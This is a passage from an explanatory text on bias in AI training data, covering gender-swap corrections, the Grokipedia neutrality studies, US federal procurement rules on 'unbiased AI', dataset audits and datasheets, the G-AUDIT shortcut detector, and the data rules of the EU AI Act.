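Fine-tuning on the uncorrected text gave better results than using the corrected text on all three standard tests, so the two-thirds drop in bias on RedditBias between the first and last rows doesn't show that the correction worked. Results for the smaller models were mixed too. Every fine-tuned version of the largest model also lost 5 to 6 percentage points on a test of common sense, whichever text it was trained on.

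The benchmarks are probably part of the explanation. The uncorrected text had far more words for men than for women and still contained its stereotypes, so it is unlikely to have taught the model to be fairer. The scores probably also respond to something else that changes with fine-tuning, such as the style of the text. Görge and colleagues note that bias tests often disagree because they measure different things. The researchers also seem to have trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

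The correction had a clear effect on the sentences about jobs, which are closer to what it was meant to change. With uncorrected text, the female share of words was 40 points higher for typically female jobs than for typically male ones. The simple swaps roughly halved that gap, and the checked swaps cut it by about a third. The gap also narrowed in the smaller models. But the swaps also made the model use more female words for every kind of job, including nursing, where it already used too many.

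The method can explain this, because it replaced words for men with words for women and never the reverse. Such one-way swaps leave the stereotype of the female nurse unchanged or strengthen it, as in the invented collection of engineers and nurses. The simple swaps probably also overcorrected. Changing about half of the sentences about men would have left more words for women than for men, and the number of sentences changed suggests that this happened. The score measures only the distance from equality, so it doesn't show which group had more words.

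The data may have played a part too. Nearly a quarter of the checked decisions about sex were wrong, and the fine-tuning text was tiny compared with the models' earlier training text. Görge and colleagues suggest that deleting stereotypes from so little text can't remove the ones a model has already learned. They recommend starting the correction in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, but say that testing this usually costs too much. It may be affordable for small models, since Li and colleagues trained theirs from scratch. Training two such models, one on the original text and one on the same text with swapped copies added, would show much more clearly whether cleaner data make a fairer model.

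## Neutrality between viewpoints

Swapping "he" for "she" changes whom a text describes, but developers and governments have also tried to control which opinions a model favours, usually in the name of neutrality. Neutrality can mean at least four things: stating only facts, giving rival views equal space, giving each view space in proportion to the evidence for it, or disclosing one's own standpoint. An encyclopedia editor could do any one of these and reasonably claim to be neutral, but the articles would be very different.

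The table shows how each policy applies to a settled empirical question and a moral dispute. The empirical question is whether vaccines cause autism, and large studies have found that they don't. The moral dispute is over whether abortion is wrong, which no study could establish.

| Policy | Do vaccines cause autism? | Is abortion wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| State only facts | Works if the editor picks the right facts. "Autism diagnoses rose as children received more vaccines" is true but misleading | The article can describe laws and medical procedures but can't address the question |
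| Give equal space | Makes a refuted claim look like half of an open debate | Works fairly well, though somebody has to decide how many views there are |
| Weight by evidence | Works | Evidence bears on side issues, such as what a ban does to birth rates |
| Disclose a standpoint | Readers learn what the editor believes, but a false claim is still false | Readers can allow for the editor's view |

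An editor therefore has to decide whether an article is about a question of fact or of values before choosing how to be neutral, and many political questions involve both. Whether to raise the minimum wage depends partly on how many jobs would disappear, which economists can study, and partly on how much a lost job matters compared with better pay for other people.

Stating only facts also requires a choice of words. In 2019 Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed an abortion law known as the "Heartbeat Bill". *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compares two encyclopedias' accounts of the signing. According to Wikipedia, the law prohibits abortions after "a fetal heartbeat is detected". Grokipedia, written by a language model, adds that DeWine was a "longstanding pro-life advocate". That is probably true, but "pro-life" is one side's name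 for itself. Koch and Posztos write of "cardiac activity" in an "embryo", which opponents of abortion might find just as partisan.

A reference work can disclose its slant and still be heavily slanted. According to Prospect, the Great Soviet Encyclopedia, which began publication in 1926, openly set out to "show the superiority of socialist culture". Its readers knew what bias to expect, but they couldn't tell from this which articles were wrong.

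### A plan to rewrite human knowledge

In June 2025 Elon Musk announced that Grok, the language model made by his company xAI, would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and that xAI would then retrain Grok on the result. Musk thought that models trained on uncorrected data contained "far too much garbage", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*. For the training, he also asked users of X, his social network, to send in "divisive facts", which he described as "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true".

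This is neutrality in the first sense, and it has the weakness shown in the table. A set of true statements can mislead if someone chose them for being divisive. The plan was also circular, because the model meant to find the errors had learned from the text that contained them.

On October 27, 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia with about 885,000 articles. According to Fortune (2025), Musk said that Grok looked at a source such as a Wikipedia page and determined "what is true, partially true or false, or missing". Tuquero (2025) reports that his team had told Grok to work through Wikipedia's top million articles and "add, modify and delete". Much of Grokipedia's text still came from Wikipedia, whose text anyone may reuse with credit.

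There is no public evidence that xAI has carried out the second half of the plan by training a model on Grokipedia or any other rewritten corpus. In August 2026, the researcher Renée DiResta still treated Grokipedia's use in training as an open question in a discussion for Lawfare. Outsiders mostly have to guess what data xAI trains Grok on. *What's in Grok?*, an independent analysis, had to estimate which datasets xAI used for Grok 3.

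AI systems cite Grokipedia. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, give an estimate of 356,000 citations by March 2026, compared with about 25 million for Wikipedia. But a chatbot can find a page through search and cite it without having been trained on it.

If xAI does train Grok on Grokipedia, the training data will include some of Grok's own answers as reference material. In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) found 1,050 citations in Grokipedia to conversations between users and Grok on X. One of these, supporting a sentence about the former Belgian prime minister Guy Verhofstadt, links to a chat in which somebody asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him.

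### Comparing the sources

Triedman and Mantzarlis collected 99.8 percent of Grokipedia's articles within three days of its launch and compared them with Wikipedia's. About 56 percent carried a notice attributing the text to Wikipedia, and these were very similar to the originals. The rest differed more, especially on controversial topics.

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to sources that Wikipedia's editors call "generally reliable" | 12.7% | 7.7% |
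| Citations to sources they call "generally unreliable" | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles with at least one source they have blacklisted | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Citations to sources with an outside quality score of at least 0.6 out of 1 | 27.4% | 21.3% |

The first three rows partly measure whether Grokipedia follows Wikipedia's rules, which Musk had rejected. The third row also exaggerates the difference because Grokipedia has nearly twice as many citations, which gives each article more chances to include a bad one. The last row is better evidence because its scores combine ratings by outside experts, and it shows a smaller gap in the same direction. Neither set of ratings covers most of the sources. Triedman works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, which belongs to the foundation behind Wikipedia, though he did this research independently.

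A later study compared nearly 18,000 of Wikipedia's most-edited pages with their Grokipedia counterparts. Many pairs matched closely, but a substantial group differed in style, sources and political leaning, according to Trinity College Dublin, where some of the researchers work.

### Measuring political slant

The first attempts to measure slant were small. *Is Grokipedia Right-Leaning?* (Eibl, Coppolillo and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to place six pairs of Wikipedia and Grokipedia articles on a left–right scale. The articles from both leaned left, Grokipedia's slightly less so.

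Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, compared 395 pairs of articles about US politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories. They mapped who supports or opposes whom in each article and found that these networks were much the same in both encyclopedias. They then had a language model label each sentence in the introductions. For some American political figures, including Donald Trump, Marco Rubio and Pete Hegseth, Grokipedia's introductions had more praise and less about disputes than Wikipedia's. Triedman and Mantzarlis noticed that Grokipedia put more emphasis on controversies in its articles on two politicians on the left, Keir Starmer and Pramila Jayapal, but they had picked these two because the articles differed so much from Wikipedia's.

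*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compares the two encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 members of government from around the world. Four language models rated each article from −2 (strongly biased against the person) to +2 (strongly biased in favour). The researchers compared these ratings with political scientists' scores for the politicians' parties on nine issues. The ratings indicated bias in 39 percent of cases for Grokipedia and 30 percent for Wikipedia, usually in the politician's favour.

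Grokipedia was more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties. A party position one standard deviation further to the right, a fairly ordinary difference between parties, was associated with a rating 0.22 points higher. Grokipedia was less favourable to politicians whose parties supported equality for gay people, and Wikipedia was more favourable to them, but both effects were under 0.1 points. Party positions explained 22 percent of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and 6 percent in Wikipedia's.

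Koch and Posztos reached a different conclusion. They studied 1,614 American politicians and used a program that estimates, sentence by sentence, whether the author supports conservatives or liberals. In February 2026, 89 percent of Republicans' biographies seemed more conservative in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia, but only 53 percent of Democrats' did. The November results were almost the same. For the 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, the shift to the right was

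0.067 + 0.227 × ideology,

where ideology runs from about −1 for the most liberal voting record to 1 for the most conservative. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia doesn't favour a party but "stretches" the spectrum, perhaps because the model describes each politician as a supporter would.

Their formula suggests that it does both. A conservative with a score of 0.5 moves 0.18 to the right, while a liberal with a score of −0.5 moves only 0.05 to the left. Moderate liberals with scores above about −0.3 move to the right. However, zero on the voting scale needn't be the political centre. They also looked for favouritism towards candidates Musk's political fund had supported and found no significant difference, but that group included only 27 Republicans.

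The two studies seem to disagree about liberals. Vlahos and colleagues found Grokipedia less favourable to people with socially liberal politics, while Koch and Posztos found that it describes the most liberal Democrats in a more liberal voice. Both findings could be right, because an article can list a senator's liberal votes at length and still criticise the senator. Koch and Posztos acknowledge that their program can't distinguish describing a position from endorsing it. The program estimated almost no chance that a conservative wrote Wikipedia's sentence about DeWine and a nearly 100 percent chance that one wrote Grokipedia's, mostly because of a few words that are probably accurate.

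### Language models as judges

The four models that Vlahos and colleagues used had very different standards. The table shows how often each rated an article neutral.

| Judge | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 34.7% | 15.2% |
| Grok | 70.0% | 65.6% |
| Mistral | 86.7% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek | 89.7% | 84.2% |

The judges rated between 10 and 65 percent of Wikipedia's articles as biased, so one judge's figure is weak evidence of how biased Wikipedia is. Comparing the two encyclopedias is more reliable, because a strict judge is strict with both. All four judges rated Wikipedia neutral more often, including Grok, which had written the other encyclopedia. Vlahos and colleagues think this shows that the slant is in the articles and not just in the judges. The agreement is some evidence for that, though the gap between the encyclopedias was smallest in Grok's ratings.

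The judges could still share a bias. Like nearly all language models, they were probably all trained on Wikipedia, and may treat its tone as the standard for neutral writing. Most leading models also leaned left in earlier tests, so the judges could rate a left-leaning article as neutral. The prompt defined neutrality much as Wikipedia does. When the researchers removed the definition for 100 pairs of articles, 86 percent of the ratings stayed the same, so the definition probably wasn't decisive. But that test can't rule out a bias the models already had.

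Nobody has checked these ratings against human ratings. A good test would give short passages to readers of different political views without telling them which encyclopedia each passage came from. Whole articles would reveal their source, because Grokipedia's are usually much longer.

### The case against Wikipedia

Musk's complaint about Wikipedia has some support. *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025) cites research that found that articles on US politics leaned left early on, but less so as they matured. According to DW, David Rozado of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, found that Wikipedia's articles more often attach negative sentiment to right-leaning terms than to left-leaning ones.

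Such a gap could have several causes. The editors may be partisan, or they may be faithfully summarising partisan sources. Wikipedia's rules favour published secondary sources, and 40 of the 100 websites it cites most are mainstream news outlets. If those outlets lean left, an accurate summary of them will too. Musk made roughly this argument when he called Wikipedia an "extension of legacy media propaganda", and it doesn't require bad faith from any editor. A third possibility is that the right-leaning figures in the sample had done more that deserved criticism. Sentiment scores can't distinguish between these explanations, just as the employer's records in an earlier section couldn't show whether the assessors were prejudiced.

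The list of unreliable sources raises the same difficulty. If conservative websites publish more false stories, excluding more of them is weighting by evidence, but if the editors hold them to a stricter standard, the list is biased. To settle this, people whom both sides trust would have to check the stories themselves.

Wikipedia's best defence is that every edit and the arguments about it are public, so critics can see how editors settled on the text and try to change it. On contested history, an article may cite Palestinian, Israeli and American Jewish historians for the same sentence, as the St. Louis Jewish Light describes. Longino thought objectivity required criticism that can change the result, and Wikipedia's process comes close to that. It doesn't guarantee a neutral article, because a like-minded majority of editors can win an open argument.

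Grokipedia did much worse on this test in 2026. Readers can suggest changes, but Grok decides on them, and by February it was also making most of the suggestions, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). DiResta and Robertson found that decisions stopped around April 24, without any announcement. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting, including some to add that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June. The log also listed as rejected some edits that it had earlier listed as accepted and that were still in the articles. Updates resumed in late September, according to Adair's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026).

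### Neutrality as a condition of sale

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order that covers language models the government buys. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, told agencies how to apply it in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025).

The order has two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and to acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

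Agencies must ask every vendor for four things:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary of the model, the system or the data, known as a "card"
- guides for users
- a way to report answers that break the principles

For some uses, an agency may also ask about training methods, hidden instructions to the model, content filters, tests for political bias, and any changes the vendor made to satisfy foreign regulators. Vendors who refuse to fix a problem can lose the contract. The memorandum gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing rules, and it expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

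None of this requires anyone to examine the training corpus. Suppose three companies sell models that favour lower taxes to the same degree. The first secretly instructed its model to favour them, the second did the same but published the instruction, and the third trained on a corpus with three times as many articles for tax cuts as against them and never noticed. Only the first has clearly broken the rule on developers, because the second disclosed its judgement and the third didn't intend one. Agencies could still object that the third model isn't a "neutral" tool, but the documents might not reveal the problem. A company that rewrote its corpus to remove what it regarded as propaganda would find it harder to claim that any slant was accidental than one that left a slanted corpus alone.

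The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), issued on May 8, goes further. Its standard contract clause says that a system "will not systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default, whatever the developer intended. Contractors must test for bias, repeat their checks every year, fix problems at their own expense and report significant changes to the training data that they know about and can disclose. The rules don't yet apply to the contractors who manage and operate the department's sites, because they are difficult to apply to research.

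Read literally, the clause conflicts with the accuracy requirement beside it. The claim that vaccines cause autism is a viewpoint, and a truthful model has to disfavour it. DiResta complains in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* that Grokipedia gave prominence to discredited researchers with retracted papers in its treatment of this question. Contracting officers will presumably interpret "viewpoint" more narrowly, but the clause doesn't specify how narrowly.

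### Whether neutrality is possible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no model can meet such a standard completely. Their reasons are roughly these:

1. Neutrality itself depends on values, such as tolerance and civility, that not everyone shares.
2. The middle of the political spectrum is also a political position.
3. Saying nothing favours whoever is already stronger.
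4. Nobody can confirm that a model is neutral, because its effects are uncertain and its makers' intentions are hidden.
5. Models learn from biased text and biased human feedback, and since their answers vary, one that is neutral on average can still give a slanted answer.

The first premise is true but less damaging than it looks, because rival parties often share those values. Fisher and colleagues accept that some forms of neutrality may be possible for people who share them. The second premise shows that a model shouldn't treat the midpoint as the truth, but it isn't an objection to a model that describes several positions without adopting any.

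The third premise concerns effects. The philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect, and thought neutrality of effect was out of reach, according to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025). Developers could still aim not to favour anyone. The fourth premise is a fair criticism of the federal order, which depends on what developers intended. But testers can compare a model's answers without knowing what its developers intended or how it affects voters. The last premise describes present methods. Some random variation between answers matters less than a consistent slant.

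Fisher and colleagues don't conclude that developers should give up. They quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and propose eight ways to approximate it. In a single answer, a model can refuse, avoid the question, present all reasonable views or label its own bias. Across many answers, it can treat all users alike, reflect each user's own views or come with a description of its leanings. The eighth approach is to have many models with different leanings. Treating users alike has a simple formula,

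*M*(*x* | *K*) ≈ *M*(*x* | *L*),

which means that the model's answer to question *x* should be about the same whether the information about the user is *K* or *L*. Someone asking where to register to vote should get equally useful directions in a conservative state and a liberal one.

Each method has drawbacks. A model that refuses political questions might not tell members of a minority what their rights are. Labels don't fully protect readers, since biased models can influence even people who know about the bias. Presenting all reasonable views requires someone to decide which are reasonable, and Fisher and colleagues warn that equal treatment can make weak claims look credible. None of the eight methods weights views by evidence, so a developer still needs another way to handle questions about vaccines.

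Degrees of neutrality are useful only if someone can measure them, and a common way to do so is with pairs of opposing prompts. A tester might ask a model 100 times for an essay in favour of a higher minimum wage and 100 times for one against it. If the model refuses 2 of the first requests and 20 of the second, the gap is 18 percentage points. The tester can measure this without knowing what the minimum wage should be. Vlahos and colleagues note that Anthropic, which makes Claude, published its own study of political bias in November 2025. Agencies can ask vendors for such results and the methods behind them. A company that tests its own model can choose questions that make the model look good, so outsiders should be able to supply others.

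Fisher and colleagues' test also shows why the marking matters. In early 2025 they found that GPT-4o, a model OpenAI has since replaced, presented several views on 99 percent of political opinion questions, while DeepSeek's R1 took sides on 21 percent. But GPT-4o also classified the answers, and in a small sample human checkers agreed with its classifications only about 75 percent of the time.

### What deleting errors can achieve

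Musk's demand is reasonable for statements that people can check. If a corpus gives the wrong date for a battle, correcting it improves the corpus and doesn't have to disadvantage any political view. But the people who correct the text also make mistakes.

Suppose a corpus contains a million factual claims, of which 2 percent are false. A model rewrites it and corrects 90 percent of the false claims, but also turns 3 percent of the true ones into false ones. It removes 18,000 errors and adds 29,400, so the number of false claims rises from 20,000 to 31,400. In general, if a share *q* of the claims is false and the model corrects a share *c* of those, rewriting helps only if the share of true claims it spoils is below

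*qc* / (1 − *q*),

which is about 1.8 percent here. The better the original text, the harder it is to improve. The new errors may also be worse than the old ones, because a million authors make different mistakes, while a single model may make the same one everywhere.

Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found no errors in Wikipedia's 700-word article about him and 32 in Grokipedia's 5,600-word one. Another Grokipedia article confused him with a baseball player of the same name who died in 2002. Adair also thought Grokipedia added details and context that Wikipedia often lacked, and that Wikipedia's article about him had too little criticism. This is only one person's experience, but it shows that a rewrite can add both information and errors. Rewriting can also leave obvious mistakes in place. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grokipedia had copied Wikipedia's statement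 that an Indian power station was "Commissioned on 1996".

In a moral dispute, an editor has no list of errors to delete. An editor who removes every argument that abortion is wrong, or every argument that it is permissible, has taken a side. Adding arguments until the two sides are equal is defensible, but it is also a choice about what the corpus should be like rather than a correction of fact.

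Even plainly false claims often belong in a training corpus. A model trained without the 1998 paper linking a vaccine to autism would be less able to explain what was wrong with it, much as models trained without toxic text were worse at recognising insults. A corpus can keep the paper, record that the journal retracted it, and include the later studies that found no link.

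## Auditing and documenting datasets

Keeping a retracted paper in a corpus is safe only if somebody has recorded the retraction. Most datasets include few such notes, so users have to do some checking. A data audit compares a dataset with a stated reference, such as a population, a second set of labels or a legal standard. Without one, an auditor can report that 30 percent of the people in a dataset are women, but not whether that is too few.

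*Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* applies this idea to microscope images. Detecting bias generally means comparing the test images with the images a program will process in use, which requires a good estimate of what those images are like. Older and younger patients may well have different diagnoses, and that difference is harmless, but there is no good reason for their slides to come from different scanners.

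### Six checks

Suppose a benefits office wants to train a model on 2,000 past claims, each labeled "needs investigation" or "in order". An auditor could make six checks.

| Check | What the auditor examines | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Where the records came from, who made them and why | The office's log of all claims |
| Coverage by group | Each group's share of the records | Its share of the people who will make claims |
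| Agreement between labellers | Two reviewers' labels for the same claims | The agreement that chance would produce |
| Blind relabelling | The original labels of a random sample | New labels from reviewers who can't see names or groups |
| Tests for proxies | How well a model guesses people's group from the other columns | Always guessing the largest group |
| Errors by group | How often a trained model is wrong about each group | The best labels available |

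An audit starts with the data's provenance because it affects how to interpret everything else. If a benefits office kept only the claims that a caseworker found suspicious, as Amsterdam did for Smart Check, the records don't represent ordinary claimants, even if they cover each group well.

Agreement between labellers can look better than it is. Suppose two reviewers each flag 10 of the same 100 claims, but only 5 of those claims are the same. They agree on 90 claims, because they both pass 85. Two people flagging a tenth of the claims at random would agree on about 82 (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa, a common measure, expresses the improvement over chance as a share of the largest possible improvement:

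(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

Even perfect agreement between reviewers wouldn't prove their labels right, since they might share a prejudice. Blind relabelling can expose this. If new reviewers overturn 10 percent of the "needs investigation" labels in group A and 30 percent in group B, the original reviewers were probably harsher on group B.

The baseline accuracy in a test for proxies depends on the sizes of the groups. If 80 percent of claimants belong to group A, always guessing A is right 80 percent of the time, so a model that predicts the group with 82 percent accuracy has learned little from the other columns.

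Errors by group need enough people in each group. If a model is wrong about 5 of 50 people, its error rate is 10 percent, and the formula used earlier for face pictures gives a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 50) = 0.083,

or about 8 percentage points either way. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 18 percent. (With so few errors the formula is rough, and a more careful one gives 4 to 21 percent.) Comparing two groups is harder. If the model is wrong about 20 percent of another 50 people, the gap of 10 points has a margin of about 14, so it could be due to chance. With 200 people in each group, the margin would fall to 7 points and the same gap would be fairly convincing.

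*Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* tests whether differences between groups could be due to chance. In its simulated audit, one model had a gap between the sexes of 0.256 on a fairness measure, and another had a gap of 0.055. Chance would produce a gap as large as the first less than 1 percent of the time, but one as large as the second 57 percent of the time. The smaller gap is therefore not evidence of bias, though it doesn't prove that the model is fair.

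### Datasheets

An auditor may be unable to find out how a dataset was made years earlier. Timnit Gebru and colleagues therefore proposed that dataset creators write a datasheet, modelled on the detailed information that comes with electronic components. The Virginia General Assembly's *AI Training Data Brief* lists the stages a datasheet should cover.

| Part of the datasheet | What the creators write down | Example |
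|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why they made the dataset | Insurers collect claims to pay bills, not to measure illness |
| Composition | What and whom it covers | About 45 percent of ImageNet's pictures come from the United States |
| Collection | How they got the records | Police mostly record drug offences where they patrol |
| Cleaning and labelling | What they changed, dropped or labelled, and by what rule | Mushrooms of unknown edibility became "poisonous" |
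| Uses | What it is and isn't suitable for | Equal numbers of male and female executives suit training, but not an economic survey |
| Distribution | Who may have a copy, and on what terms | Some medical notes are too personal to share |
| Maintenance | Who corrects mistakes and removes records | People in FHIBE can withdraw their pictures, so old copies go out of date |

Creators of language datasets can also write a data statement, which explains why they chose the texts, which varieties of language are in them and who the annotators were.

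A datasheet can warn people about a fault, such as the doubtful mushroom labels, but it doesn't fix it. Creators also can't document a prejudice they don't know they have. If Franglen had written a datasheet at St George's, he might have described the penalties for foreign surnames as a faithful summary of earlier admissions decisions.

Missing documentation also limits what later reviewers can conclude. *State of abdominal CT datasets* found no established checklist for judging public collections of medical images as training data, so it adapted one from tools for related purposes. It rated the risk of seven kinds of bias as low, moderate or high, and used "not available" where there was too little documentation to judge.

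### A tool for medical data

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, by Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), describes G-AUDIT, an auditing tool from Johns Hopkins University and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) and The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* reported on the tool in July and August 2026.

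The audit looks for shortcuts, which are patterns that help a model get the right answer in its training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. Mathias Unberath, one of the researchers, gives the example of skin photographs from two clinics. Doctors at the cancer clinic often include a ruler to track a tumour's growth, while those at the general clinic don't. A model can learn to associate rulers with cancer and then do badly on smartphone photographs.

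G-AUDIT measures two things about each recorded attribute, such as a patient's age or the year of a picture. Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the label:

utility = *H*(label) − *H*(label, given the attribute),

where *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose half the pictures show cancer, and there are rulers in 80 percent of the cancer pictures and 20 percent of the others. Before anyone looks for a ruler, the uncertainty is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. Afterwards the odds are 80 to 20 one way or the other, and the uncertainty is 0.72 bits. The ruler's utility is therefore 0.28, before an adjustment that the researchers make for chance.

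Detectability is how well another model can guess the attribute from the picture. It matters because a diagnostic model usually gets only the picture, so it can't exploit a ruler it can't detect. The researchers split the data into parts and always test the guessing model on a part it didn't train on.

The model might guess an attribute such as age from the tumour itself, if cancer patients tend to be older. To avoid counting this as a shortcut, the researchers train one guessing model on cancer pictures and another on the rest. They don't split the data by outcome when the features help to cause the outcome, because that can create false correlations. Among patients who died, for instance, those without wounds are more likely to have had a disease, even if wounds and disease are unrelated among patients in general.

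The researchers tried G-AUDIT on 25,331 skin pictures with labels for cancer.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and image size ranked as the greatest risks, probably because they indicate which camera or clinic a picture came from. The guessing model could still predict the original size after the researchers had resized every picture to the same dimensions.

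To estimate the possible damage, the researchers added an artificial mark to the pictures and linked it to the label as closely as the real attributes were. They then tested models on pictures where the link was reversed. The models' AUC fell by about 0.2. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random cancer picture above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. This drop is close to a worst case, since few clinics would have pictures that completely reverse the pattern.

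They also had models check 5,201 passages from doctors' notes for language that stigmatises patients. For two of the three kinds of language, the medical specialty was more useful than the patient's race or sex. The Jerusalem Post reported this but left out an important qualification in the paper. All the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were women, and about 95 percent of the paediatric patients were black, so a model that relies on specialty can still treat patients differently by sex or race.

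In 34,386 intensive-care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature. A model might learn from what the staff chose to measure as well as from how ill the patient was.

There is good reason to think the method can find shortcuts. *Data AUDIT* (2023) tested its forerunner on medical images with artificial marks hidden in them, so the correct findings were known in advance. The forerunner reliably detected marks that were almost imperceptible.

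But a high score doesn't show that an attribute is a problem. Age may be a legitimate clue to skin cancer, and Drenkow and colleagues leave that judgement to medical experts. G-AUDIT also can't detect whether the labels are right. If doctors overdiagnosed a disease in one group, group membership would have high utility, just as it would if the disease were really more common in that group.

Low utility doesn't rule out every problem either. Skin colour's score of zero means it gave no information about the cancer labels in this collection, but a model could still do badly on dark skin if there were too few pictures of it. The tool can examine only recorded attributes, so it could miss the rulers unless somebody had noted which pictures contained one.

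### Article 10 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is due to make checks like these compulsory for some systems. Its most detailed requirements, including those on data in Article 10, apply to "high-risk" systems. These include many systems that affect hiring, education and public benefits, and some parts of medical devices.

According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 10*, the data for training and testing must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors". They must also be as complete as possible for the system's intended purpose. The Commission's non-binding summary on the same page leaves out "sufficiently" and "to the best extent possible", which makes the standard sound impossible to meet. Developers must also:

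- state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure
- examine the data for biases that could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs
- take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases
- identify gaps in the data and how to address them
- allow for the place and setting where people will use the system

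The duty to state assumptions could be the most useful requirement in Article 10 of the EU AI Act. A hospital's software supplier would have to write down whether its label was supposed to measure cost or illness. Asking that question revealed the flaw in the health score. The clause about outputs that influence future inputs describes the feedback in patrol records. But Article 10 doesn't define bias or specify how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

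The rules for stand-alone systems were due to apply in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

| Date | What applies |
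|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Permission to use sensitive data to look for bias (Article 4a) |
| December 2, 2027 | Article 10, for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| August 2, 2028 | Article 10, for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| August 2, 2030 | The high-risk rules, for older systems intended for public authorities |

In December 2026, Article 10 is law, but nobody has to comply with it yet. Other systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A company could therefore launch a hiring system in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged.

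### Using sensitive data to look for bias

To measure errors by group, an auditor has to know who belongs to each group. But a list of people's ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation can do serious harm if it leaks or if someone later uses it for another purpose. European data protection law prohibits processing such data unless an exception applies, as *EU Digital Laws* explains. Sex, age and nationality aren't specially protected, so auditors can examine them under the ordinary rules.

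The original AI Act made an exception for developers of high-risk systems. The Omnibus moved this exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. Because of its place in the Act, Article 4a has a start date of February 2025, before the Omnibus existed, so that developers can look for bias before Article 10 applies.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* lists six conditions. The organisation must:

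1. show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be good enough
2. limit reuse and apply strong security, including replacing names with codes
3. control and document who has access
4. keep the data from other parties
5. delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the storage period ends, whichever comes first
6. record why it needed the data

These protections are reasonable, and European data protection authorities had asked lawmakers to keep the exception narrow, according to the National Law Review. But the protections suit a single check better than continued monitoring, because an organisation that deletes the data after a correction can't use it a year later to find out whether the correction still works. The fourth condition also seems to prevent an outside auditor from seeing individual records, so the auditor might have to send tests to the company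 and trust the totals it returns.

Guessing people's groups, for instance from surnames, avoids having to ask them but can hide part of a gap in error rates. Suppose a model is wrong about 10 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B. The groups are equal in size, and the guesses put a fifth of each group in the other. The people guessed to be in A then have an error rate of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12 percent, and those guessed to be in B have 18 percent, so the measured gap is 6 points instead of 10.

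Extending the exception to other systems "does not create any obligation" to look for bias, so an organisation that would prefer not to know about a gap can cite privacy as a reason not to check. Refusing to collect the data protects people from one kind of harm but makes discrimination against them harder to prove, as it did at St George's.

### What the technical standards leave open

Companies will probably rely on technical standards to work out what Article 10 requires. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, explain that a developer that follows an official European standard under the Act can presume it has complied. The effect of Article 10 therefore depends heavily on how the standards define quality and bias.

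ISO/IEC 5259, a series on data for machine learning from the international bodies ISO and IEC, defines data quality as meeting the organisation's own "data requirements for a specified context". The definition is sensible, because nobody can judge data without knowing what they are for, but it lets the organisation set its own test. St George's could have met the definition by requiring gradings that matched those of its own panel.

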